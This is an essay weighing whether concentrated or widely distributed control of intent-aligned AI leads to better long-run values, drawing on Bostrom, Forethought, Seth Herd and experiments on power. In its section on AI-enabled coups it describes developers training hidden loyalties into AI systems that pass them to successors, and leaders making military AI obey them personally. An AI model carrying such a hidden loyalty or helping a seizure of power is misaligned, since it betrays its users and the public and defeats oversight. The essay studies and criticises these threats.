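# Concentrated or widely distributed control of aligned AI: how to judge which leads to better long-run values

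## What is being compared

Control of advanced AI could end up with a few people or with very many, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which would lead to a better long-run future. Their disagreement concerns intent-aligned AI, which reliably does what the people directing it intend, whatever their values are.

Two hypothetical futures with AI of this kind illustrate the comparison. In the first, twenty people direct the strongest systems. They are the heads of one company, some officials and their closest advisers. Factories, laboratories and police forces run on AI labour, so the twenty need nobody else's cooperation, and no court or parliament can stop them. They decide what people may own and, in time, what happens to the planets and stars beyond Earth. In the second future, several billion people have a say. Some own AI systems outright, others vote on what public systems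 do, and they disagree about religion, animals and whether to leave Earth. The AI is equally obedient in both futures. The question is which world would come to act on better values, and which features of the arrangement would make the difference.

Making AI obedient does not settle how widely control of it is distributed or which values prevail in the long run. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI which does what its operators want gives them immense power, because it replaces the people whose work they used to need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against the all-or-nothing view, held by some who expect superintelligence, that once alignment succeeds, humanity can hand its remaining problems to the machines. It lists a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the remaining dangers, and adds that agreements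 to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

The twenty-person world is plausible. AI systems have grown bigger and moved into ever larger data centres, as *All Watched Over* (2026) observes, and the few parties able to pay for them might capture all the economic value they generate. Not everyone thinks that world would be the worse of the two. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, and concludes that the fewer people who control it at first, the better. It claims that most people now in power would bring about very good though not ideal outcomes.

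A powerholder is a person or group that decides how a significant share of future resources is used. Control is concentrated when one person or a few people direct the strongest AI without any effective check. It is distributed when very many people with different values share power over AI and its products. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets a stricter test for the extreme case: AI must have enabled a small group to severely disempower a majority, and this disempowerment must be structurally entrenched. Twenty directors whom a parliament could dismiss would not meet this test because their power is not entrenched.

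### Number, variety, enforcement and right

Arguments about concentration often fail to distinguish four things. The first is the number of powerholders. The second is how much their values differ, which can't be reliably judged from their number. Ten thousand members of a party that admits only true believers may hold fewer distinct values than a dozen people from hostile traditions. *The value of moral diversity*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes in its models that powerholders differ as much as two random living people. It concedes that they would be far more alike after most seizures of power, because people who take power together, such as colleagues at one AI laboratory, tend to share a background. An assessment of a proposed council should therefore consider how its members are chosen as well as how many there are.

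Enforcement is fragmented when no body can force all powerholders to follow a rule or make a contribution. This is different from distributed control, though people easily confuse the two. Billions of voters can share control while living under a single tax authority. Two dictators who split the planet between them, each unchecked at home, may have no way to enforce any rule on each other.

Another question is whether the powerholders gained their position legitimately. *AI centralization and the One Ring* considers an AI project that abruptly takes power away from every other country, organisation and person. The process would be illegitimate even if many of those who lost power ended up happy with the results. By contrast, persuading people to adopt one's values is legitimate, and so, by present standards, is getting rich by selling things. Forethought likewise treats illegitimacy as an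 objection to coups, separate from anything in its models. It lists bad selection as a further objection, because the ways in which a few people gain power often favour the wrong people.

Four imagined worlds show how these features come apart.

| Arrangement | Powerholders | Variety of values | Enforcement | Rightfully gained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected world government | Billions of voters | Wide | Unified | Yes, if elections are fair |
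| Coup by insiders | Twenty | Narrow | Unified | No |
| Sovereign enclaves | Thousands of founders | Wide across enclaves, narrow inside each | Fragmented | Doubtful: founders grabbed land by arriving first |
| Taxed federation | Thirty member governments | Wide | Unified for one tax and a few rules, otherwise left to members | Yes, if each people ratified the treaty |

The elected government and the coup have equal enforcement power but little else in common. The federation has barely more powerholders than the coup, but their values vary far more. An arrangement can also change in practice while its formal rules stay the same. Suppose the thirty governments all come to rely on one company's AI for moral and political advice. There would still be thirty governments, but the differences in their values could disappear within a few years. The first sign might be that they give similar answers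 to a question that used to divide them.

### Singletons, tyrannical and otherwise

An extreme form of unified enforcement is the singleton, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

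A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic both fit the definition of a singleton, and a moral code might too. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can detect those who don't, joining benefits even people who don't believe in it, and the code may spread to everyone without a ruler. A singleton can also contain enormous variety, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants may choose its goals. A superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and a few other background conditions might go almost unnoticed in daily life. In the table, the coup and the elected government would be singletons if nobody could challenge them. The federation would also be one if its centre were secure, even though it governs few things.

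All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for space that burns up the resources the racers wanted. But Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would have no other states to check it or help it recover. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours supply both technology and an example to follow. A bad singleton might also last forever if surveillance and mind control could suppress every internal challenge. That would be the extreme case of lock-in, a condition in which some value or institution can no longer change, or can change only with great difficulty.

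Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. The historical part of his case is weak, since he extrapolates from the long growth of bands into chiefdoms, states and international bodies. He also names technologies that could favour a singleton, including AI, and says cryptography could hinder some kinds. If he is right, though, much of the choice is between kinds of singleton, and opposing world government as such would overlook that choice.

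### What "better values" can mean

People can judge one set of values better than another even if they doubt that there is a moral truth to measure them by. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone thinks. If realism is true, an arrangement of control does well when the people with power come to see those facts and act on them. An antirealist, who rejects this view, can still care how the future goes and fear that it will go against the values she would hold after careful thought. MacAskill therefore suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection, in which she examines and revises her values in the light of arguments, evidence and experience.

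Most of the arguments still apply when restated in antirealist terms. However, two antirealists might reflect without error and reach different values, so the same arrangement could lead to better values by one's standards and worse values by the other's. A realist would have to say that at least one of them had made a mistake. Someone who wants to leave the choice between realism and antirealism open can still check whether powerholders would hear serious criticism, whether they could change course after hearing it, and how much room would remain for people who disagree with them.

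MacAskill suggests aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He thinks it would plausibly combine very low existential risk with many flourishing moral viewpoints, open options and thoughtful decisions. This aim is not entirely neutral, since someone certain of a revealed truth has little reason to keep options open. But it helps identify bad proposals that would turn out well only if their designers' present opinions were correct.

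### How narrow the target may be

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that many rich and peaceful futures would fall well short of the best we could achieve. If almost all such futures were about as good as possible, it would hardly matter who directed the AI, provided they were not cruel or reckless. The paper defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a near-best future as one with at least 90 percent of that value, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50 percent. For comparing ways of controlling AI, a looser sense of near-best is enough: a future that achieves most of the value that was achievable.

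These percentages are claims about which gambles are better. If a future has less than half the value of the best one, then a coin-flip between the best future and extinction is preferable to getting that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this sounds wrong when the future is wonderful. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace on a restored Earth, and then look for ways it could still lose most of the available value without making anyone in it discontented. Its citizens might own digital minds as people now own software, and leave those minds far worse off than they could have been. They might fill the world with bliss when knowledge and friendship also mattered, or do the reverse. They might stay around one star when they could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives.

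A toy model shows how a few such errors compound. Each of several factors gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. With five factors, the average score is one half, but the average product is one half to the fifth power, about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. This assumes the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may be wise about other things too, and if all five scores were always equal, the average product would be one sixth.

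The target is narrowest for someone with linear values, on which doubling the resources always doubles the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A society that spread further would also have to devote most of its resources to the best uses to hit the target, because they expect those uses to yield far more value per unit of matter and energy than almost any other.

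People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which are common even though few ways of shaping metal produce one. In that essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, given survival, is 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. He had earlier put it below 1 percent, then moved close to 10 before coming down a little. These are considered guesses, not measurements, but they imply large stakes. MacAskill calculates that if the chance of survival is 80 percent and surviving futures are worth 10 percent of the best feasible value, making survival certain would add 2 percent of that best value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent.

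Who holds power affects whether anyone aims at the right values. Most powerholders might converge on those values and act on them, and then even a dictator could do well. Alternatively, only some might, and they would have to bargain with the rest. They could do this through moral trade, an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better by its own moral view. They could also jointly pay for a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and that benefits them all whoever pays. To study such bargains, Forethought sorts powerholders into types. A promoter (the original word is "bodhisattva") is devoted to the correct values, a rival wants the same resources for incompatible uses, an easygoer is content with a modest share, and a destroyer would ruin everything.

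The main objection to the premise is that many people's values are not linear. If extra resources add less and less value, a kind and prosperous civilisation around a single star may already have most of what there is to gain, and many possible futures would be close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that few versions of this view have that implication. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny, and over such a small range a flattening curve is almost a straight line, so the view behaves like a linear one. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and goods and bads level off separately, one star system's worth of misery would cancel at least half the achievable value, however many galaxies were flourishing.

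The target does become wide if humanity's bads are first subtracted from its goods and only the net value levels off. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this version hard to believe. It implies that a million galaxies of horror and a million of happiness would together be no better than extinction, but that adding one happy star system would make the whole mostly great.

Their reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, since a person may find that oddity easier to accept than a coin-flip with extinction. Forethought, whose models assume linear values, grants that the correct values may well have diminishing returns and thinks this would probably strengthen the case for variety among powerholders. Diminishing returns would also change what to look for in an arrangement. With linear values, what matters most is who gets the distant galaxies and what they want them for, but if the target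 is wide, an arrangement that reliably prevents cruelty and ruin already secures most of what matters, even if no promoter ever holds a share.

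## Who would hold the power, and by what right

If control of aligned AI were concentrated, the people who held it would have won it rather than been chosen for their wisdom, and how they won it would affect what sort of people they were. A fair comparison is therefore between distributed control and control by the few who would probably win power, not control by ideally wise rulers.

Power is still fairly spread out. According to *Extreme power concentration*, electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, even the richest country's share of world income is at most a quarter, and no single company's share reaches 1 percent. A group of twenty would therefore have to gain far more power before it controlled everything.

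### Routes to concentrated control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a probability of about 23 percent that a group of fewer than 25 people will come to control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and is intent-aligned. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8 percent, mainly because a government can notice when one of its own companies is growing too strong and intervene.

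These figures are one person's judgement, and their ranges are wide. To produce them, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistencies between guesses, but it can't add evidence. The 23 percent is also conditional on two assumptions. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that both hold would put the risk from these routes at about 14 percent. The remaining 77 percent is not the chance of distributed control, since it includes worlds in which a few hundred party officials decide everything.

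The low figure for companies is open to dispute. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capabilities, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. While that lasts, a government that distrusts one company can buy from another. But Cotra also expects states to need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, until every military depends on it completely. She thinks this dependence would be especially precarious during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A government might then see a company becoming too powerful and be unable to act, because its army and police would run on that company's systems.

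A small lead can also become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for two economies on the same growth path, one of them *c* years ahead. If output at time *t* is a constant *E* raised to the power *tⁿ*, the ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's is *E* raised to the power (*t* + *c*)*ⁿ* − *tⁿ*. This ratio stays the same under ordinary exponential growth, where *n* is 1. But if *n* is 2, growth keeps accelerating, and with *E* equal to 2 and a lead of one year, the leader's economy is 8 times as large as the laggard's after one year and 2,048 times as large after five. Nobody knows whether growth would accelerate like this, or for how long, and the laggard might copy or steal the leader's methods in the meantime.

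A group could gain power faster by force than through growth. A foreign enemy, staff at the companies that build an automated army, or politicians already in office might take control of it. If the politicians did so, it would be a "self-coup". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a foreign enemy would find cyberattacks particularly attractive, because a successful attack can give the attacker control of the weapons as well as disarm the defender.

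Power could also concentrate without anyone seizing it. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a United States where elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

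A related scenario may not even involve oligarchs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. That need disappears as machines replace people in more and more roles, and companies that profit from the replacement use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion in its favour. This could happen without anyone planning it and leave a few owners in charge, or nobody at all. Anyone who watched only for coups would miss it. An earlier sign would be that elections still changed the government but no longer changed any decision that the largest owners of AI cared about.

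### How AI removes the need for cooperation

Rulers have always needed other people. *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay Dean Ball wrote at OpenAI but presents as his own view, divides that need into three parts. Soldiers and police had to be willing to use force, officials had to run the bureaucracy, and workers had to pay the taxes that funded both. AI could meet all three needs through autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres, which would leave the population with little to bargain with.

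Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the same reasoning to sudden seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who attempt a coup have needed accomplices, and accomplices can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had tanks in the streets, but elite troops would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters with machines that obey orders would not need human accomplices.

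The paper describes three ways in which a small group could exploit this. A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey him personally, so that it would carry out his orders even when they were illegal. Developers could train hidden loyalties into systems that other people buy and trust, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to the successors they help to build. Finally, a few people inside a leading project could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers and win over officials before anyone else had comparable help.

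Solving alignment would not stop people from using AI to seize power. An intent-aligned system that takes orders from a general will help him plan a coup if he wants one. A system with a hidden loyalty is also aligned, but with the person who trained it rather than the one who bought it.

A small group would still depend on other people for some time, because data centres will need technicians and chip factories will need engineers, and a strike by either could hurt a new regime. If many people have equally strong AI, those who resist the group will have it too. The danger should therefore be greatest when machines can do most jobs but only a few people can use the best machines. One way to assess an arrangement is to count the people whose refusal would still stop an unlawful order. The arrangement is failing if that number falls each year, even if the constitution stays the same.

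### What each route selects for

Each route to power favours different people. An autocrat whose country wins the AI race has risen through a system that rewards loyalty to superiors and removing rivals at the right time. A democratic leader who joins forces with a company must have won over voters, which screens out some kinds of cruelty, but must then be willing to discard the limits of the office. Company founders need to tolerate risk, raise money and outmanoeuvre their boards, but nobody has tested how they treat opponents they can't fire. Oligarchs who gain control slowly may need little more than early wealth and patience. These are inferences from what each route demands, since nobody has measured the traits of the people who succeed.

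All the routes that involve a seizure also select for people willing to take unchecked power. Even if the earlier claim is true and most people now in power would bring about very good outcomes, we could conclude little about those who would seize control, because more scrupulous leaders would be more likely to hold back. But a decent person might still seize power because she believed somebody worse was about to.

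The greatest worry is people with dangerous characters. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on people who score very high on at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends) and sadism. They point out that dictators with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and argue that people like this often rise to power. With advanced technology, such people could cause extinction or suffering on a vast scale.

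The historical cases support the claim that malevolent people can gain supreme power, but they can't show how often it happens, because a list of infamous dictators leaves out ordinary ones. Historians also infer a dictator's character partly from his crimes, so explaining the crimes by his character is circular. Some rulers may have become callous after they took office, which is part of the question of how power changes its holder.

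Studies of less powerful leaders give weaker results. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) assessed 203 managers and other professionals and found that about 4 percent, or roughly eight people, reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy. That rate is well above the general population's, but the participants' companies had chosen them for management training. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled earlier research and found only a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Such studies include few leaders with military power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* describes its own treatment of the subject as exploratory and calls the danger only plausible.

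Even so, a weak tendency can matter if it operates several times on the way to the top. Suppose that 1 person in 100 is highly malevolent, and that malevolent people are three times as likely as others to get through each of four stages. The four stages together multiply their odds by 81, so the probability that the person at the top is highly malevolent is about 45 percent. If their advantage at each stage is only 1.2 times, the probability is about 2 percent. If power were spread evenly over the same population, malevolent people would hold about 1 percent of it in either case. Both advantages are invented figures, and the evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

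Institutions can change which traits a route to power favors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grows into a world government. In that case, it tentatively prefers a government-led project to a company-led one, because corporate governance is neither designed for controlling political power nor tested in that role. By default, a company's AGI would obey either the chief executive or the governing bodies, and a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

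This preference is in tension with the finding that heads of government account for most of the risk. A state project would put AGI under courts, elections and legislatures, which have at least some record of restraining rulers, but it would also give someone who already commands soldiers easier access to AGI. The choice depends on whether those institutions could overrule the leader in practice. Where they can't, moving the project from a company to the state would remove one of the few remaining rivals to the leader's power.

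### Right and results

Suppose the selection went well and the twenty directors were kind. Many people would still object that the twenty had no right to rule.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks the wrong lies in domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a gentle master is still unfree because he depends on his master's mood. *On the People's Terms* (2012) adds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. A citizen who dislikes a decision can then attribute it to bad luck rather than to a hostile ruler. People under the twenty could never do that, which explains why an abrupt takeover can be illegitimate even if those who lost power end up happy.

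The American philosopher Niko Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He doubts that the mere ability to interfere is the problem, since anyone's neighbours could band together and overpower them, and by that standard nobody would ever be free. In *Rule Over None* (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the complaint is about being another person's inferior. Democracy answers it by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions, so that nobody is anyone else's subject.

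On both views, rule by the twenty is wrong, and some forms of distributed control are doubtful too. If billions of people own some AI but a few thousand own a million times more than the rest, the majority may still live at the mercy of those few thousand and rank below them. Judging such a case requires knowing how unequal the shares are and whether the smallest holders can refuse the demands of the largest, as well as how many people hold power.

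On the instrumental view of legitimacy, the right to rule depends only on results. Richard Arneson, who defends this view, argues that nobody has a right to power over others unless the arrangement leads to better results, above all for people's basic rights, than any feasible alternative. Democracy, too, is justified only if it works better. If rule by the twenty did more for people's rights than any feasible alternative, they would be entitled to rule.

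This is less permissive than it looks. An elected government would also lose its right to rule if it did worse than a feasible alternative, and the twenty would lose theirs as soon as a better arrangement became available. Somebody has to judge whether that has happened, and if the twenty do so themselves, their right to rule depends on their own report of their performance.

Concentrated power can be both legitimate and temporary. The early Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator in an emergency, with a specific task and a term of at most six months. For centuries, most dictators gave up the office on time. The custom failed when generals had armies loyal to them personally, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. An AI project could hold a similar mandate, for instance to stop a dangerous weapons programme within two years, if a legitimate authority granted it and could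 revoke it.

Such a mandate limits its holder only if the people who can revoke it control enough force to carry out the revocation. If the project's own AI runs the police, a parliament can vote to end the mandate but can't enforce the vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow, because one must also explain how influence turns harmful and why the means of correction fail. A mandate that others can revoke in practice is one of those means. Warning signs would include a second extension of the deadline, an expansion of the task to include dealing with opposition to the project, and a successor system that the granting authority can't switch off.

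Permission to rule carries less weight if people can't later withdraw it. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte dissolved the French parliament by force in December 1851 and within weeks held a plebiscite in which the great majority approved. His opponents were in prison or in exile, and the press was censored. Twenty rulers with persuasive AI could probably win an even larger majority. Even a fair vote would raise the question of how one generation could give away every later generation's say.

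### Whether a good outcome could excuse a seizure

Suppose the twenty seize control illegally, prevent a war and govern well, and a century later most people are glad they did. The good outcome would not be enough to justify the seizure, because the twenty could not have known how it would end. They had to act on the chances of it going well, and their confidence in themselves was poor evidence of those chances.

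A person's sincere belief that she would use power well is weak evidence that she would. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 10 of the people able to seize power would use it well. Of those who would, 90 percent sincerely believe it, but so do 80 percent of the others. Someone who holds the belief then has about an 11 percent chance of being right, compared with 10 percent before we knew what she believed. To trust her, we would need evidence that bad rulers couldn't easily produce, such as a record of giving up power when she could have kept it.

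The case for seizing power is strongest for someone who combines the instrumental view with linear values. If humanity would otherwise miss most of the achievable value, as MacAskill guesses, a seizure that doubled the value humanity achieved could add galaxies of flourishing lives. For such a person, no ordinary wrong to the people of one planet could outweigh that gain. But every would-be ruler with a vision of the good can make the same argument, including those whose visions are wrong. An instrumentalist therefore has a reason to support a firm norm against seizures, even one that forbids a few that would have turned out well.

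Others will say that the calculation leaves out freedom from domination. If that freedom is part of a good life, a future of permanent unaccountable rule lacks something valuable, however pleasant it is otherwise. In the toy model where errors multiply, a low score on that factor would lower the value of the whole future.

A seizure of power is harder to judge when it would prevent something worse, such as a sadist's coup that is only hours away. Pettit and Kolodny could accept that someone may break the law to stop the coup. But an emergency that justifies taking power doesn't give anyone a right to keep it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard and breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive. The hiker may burn the furniture for warmth, but he owes the owner compensation and the cabin doesn't become his.

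People who seize power only to prevent a disaster will restore others' ability to remove them once the danger has passed. From the first day, they will also avoid steps that would make this impossible, such as retraining the army's AI to obey only them. Outsiders can check whether they do both without knowing their motives. If they announce after the danger has passed that the public isn't ready yet, the emergency is no longer the reason they are in charge.

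## Whether a few secure rulers would come to better values

The alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in 2026 that people who win unchecked power through ambition or force might still become better people once they have it. If they ruled for centuries with nothing to fear, their starting values would matter less than the ones they eventually settled on. This is one of his two reasons for wanting very few people to control superintelligence at first. The other is the danger of giving many people access to it.

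### Why security might improve a ruler

Herd thinks that fear, greed and bad information caused most of the cruelty of past rulers. Monarchs who lost power often faced death or torture, as did their families, so rulers had reason to crush rivals early. King Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo, and his agents brutalised the Congolese to get it. Advisers told rulers what they wanted to hear. The party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

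A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, he could make all his subjects rich while giving up almost nothing, and he could get a true answer to any question. Herd also believes that the vast majority of people wish others more good than ill. When that wish is weak, people have often not acted on it because they would have had to give up too much. Once generosity requires almost no sacrifice, even a slight preference for other people's happiness could be enough to make a ruler generous.

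Herd then argues that the ruler's values would improve, since circumstances shape character much more than people usually assume. A secure ruler would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. He could order it to soften its answers, but he would remember giving the order, whereas ordinary self-deception goes unnoticed. He would also have little reason to bind himself to his present opinions, since that would limit his freedom. Herd expects most people who reflected like this for long enough to arrive at a roughly libertarian kind of utilitarianism. They would let others live as they liked and promote others' happiness, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects.

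Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent. He expects the very bad outcomes to come mainly from rulers who are extremely sadistic or lack empathy. "Good" here means that the people living in that future would approve of it, and so would most thoughtful people today. A common-sense utopia around one star would pass this test even if it missed most of the achievable value. Herd also sees a substantial chance of near-optimal outcomes but gives no figure.

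Herd's range of 1 to 10 percent depends heavily on who wins power. In the earlier four-stage calculation, the chance of a malevolent ruler reaches 10 percent once malevolent people are about 1.8 times as likely as others to get through each stage, so the range assumes that the competition for power favours them only moderately.

He calls his figures unreliable guesses and says he has found almost no close analysis of what people would do with unlimited power. He grants that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers and stick to bad decisions. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, because averaging its members' wishes would dilute those of a monstrous member. Democratic direction of the group would, in his view, be better still. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand the risks better.

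### Motives that would survive safety

The pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated Herd privately and drew the opposite lesson from Leopold. The same king was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, so cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than his subjects. The example can't settle the matter, because in the Congo Leopold had both unchecked power and an economic motive for abuse, the rubber that grew there. A ruler with superintelligence would have unchecked power without that economic motive.

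However, a ruler may harm his subjects even if he has no use for them. As cousin_it observes, the early United States had little need of Native Americans' labour, and that did not save them. Herd would reply that settlers wanted the land they lived on, whereas a ruler with galaxies to spare would not need anyone's land. But a ruler that rich could design new creatures and prefer them to existing people, who would have no way to object. A well-meaning ruler could also be dangerous if he used his power to remake everyone according to his religion or ideology.

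The behaviour of very rich people gives a rough idea of how generous a ruler might be when giving requires little sacrifice. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income. Billionaires still compete with one another, so they are an imperfect model for a ruler without rivals. Even 6 percent of a galactic economy would make everyone on Earth extremely wealthy, which is enough for Herd's "good" outcome. On linear values, though, what the ruler did with the other 94 percent would matter far more.

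The ruler might keep spending on himself because his wants never run out. Forethought notes that a person can want galaxies as a collector wants stamps, or want ever more shrines to his own image. One reader of the debate pointed out that rivalry over status can also continue when everyone is safe, since many people today face little physical danger and still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd accepts that status would remain a motive, but expects it to do much less harm than the fear of being tortured. An intelligent adviser would also know that the easiest way for a ruler to win admiration is to give people what they want. But the ruler could instead have his AI shape the culture so that everyone admired him, and he would then lose the honest criticism that was supposed to improve him.

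Another reader argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their values because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler who could always distract himself might never feel the need. The reader imagined an all-powerful three-year-old who faces no difficulties and doesn't mature unless he asks to. He seems unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and the same might be true of an adult with unlimited power.

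A very long life would not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose that each day a ruler has a small chance *a* of asking for a serious challenge to his values, and a small chance *b* of changing himself or his adviser in a way that ensures he never will. The probability that he asks first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* is three times *a*, he has only a 25 percent chance of ever asking, even if he lives for a million years. Herd's optimism about centuries of reflection is therefore justified only if *b* is much smaller than *a*, which would be true if rulers rarely made irreversible changes to their own minds.

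In reply to such objections, Herd has said that his argument doesn't depend on the ruler's values changing. He thinks the average person's values, applied with great power and intelligence, would already produce good things for people, animals and sentient AI. This is easier to defend than the claim that power improves a ruler's values, but it only gives reason to expect that the ruler's subjects would be comfortable, not that he would discover what he has overlooked.

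### Experiments on power and conduct

Psychologists have studied how power changes people, mostly by giving volunteers a little of it for a short time. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) sets out an influential theory, which defines power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by providing or withholding resources or by punishing them. It proposes that having power makes people attend to rewards and act on their impulses, while lacking it makes them watch for threats and hold back. A 2025 meta-analysis of 813 independent samples and almost 270,000 participants found good support for the theory.

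According to Keltner and colleagues, powerful people show more restraint if they must account for their actions or might lose their position. A secure ruler would face neither constraint. On this theory, he would act more freely on whatever he already wanted, which might make him more generous or more cruel, depending on his character. The theory gives no reason to expect his wants to improve.

Many of the experiments only ask people to imagine or remember having power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used real money instead. The researchers recruited 478 people from business classes at a Swiss university and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers and decided how much they and their followers earned. With one follower, the default was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower.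 A leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which left the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180 in total.

The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose one of the two options that enriched him and made the group poorer overall.

| | Three options | Four options |
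|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power is only one possible explanation for this pattern. The fourth option offered a larger bribe as well as more discretion. When leaders had three followers, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60 for the same 50-point gain, so leaders may have felt they were hurting each person less.

In a second experiment, participants first voted on what a responsible leader should do, and about 4 percent of the future leaders endorsed taking the extra money. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 of them two more followers in the second stage and the most lucrative option in the third. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed taking the money, 47 percent of those with little power never took it in the second or third stage, compared with 19 percent of those whose power grew.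 Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty took less at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power.

Power had the largest effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) studied whether narcissism could explain why power corrupts such people. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, all 206 participants heard that they had the best leadership score. Half then became the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, while the others had equal control. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* concludes from this work that high testosterone promotes the socially destructive part of narcissism in people who hold power. That fits cousin_it's prediction that an unchecked ruler would drift towards self-aggrandisement. However, *No evidence for an association of testosterone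 and cortisol hair concentrations* found no relation between testosterone and how much young adults shared in a similar money game. It examined testosterone by itself, so it doesn't refute the claim that testosterone matters when people gain power.

Studies have not settled whether power makes people less helpful. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found no significant overall effect of a temporary feeling of power, though the effect depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. *When those who know do share* tested whether power makes people withhold important information from their group. The correlation fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third, a pattern that is common when an early result overstates an effect. *Elevated Power Promotes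 Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power can make people more helpful.

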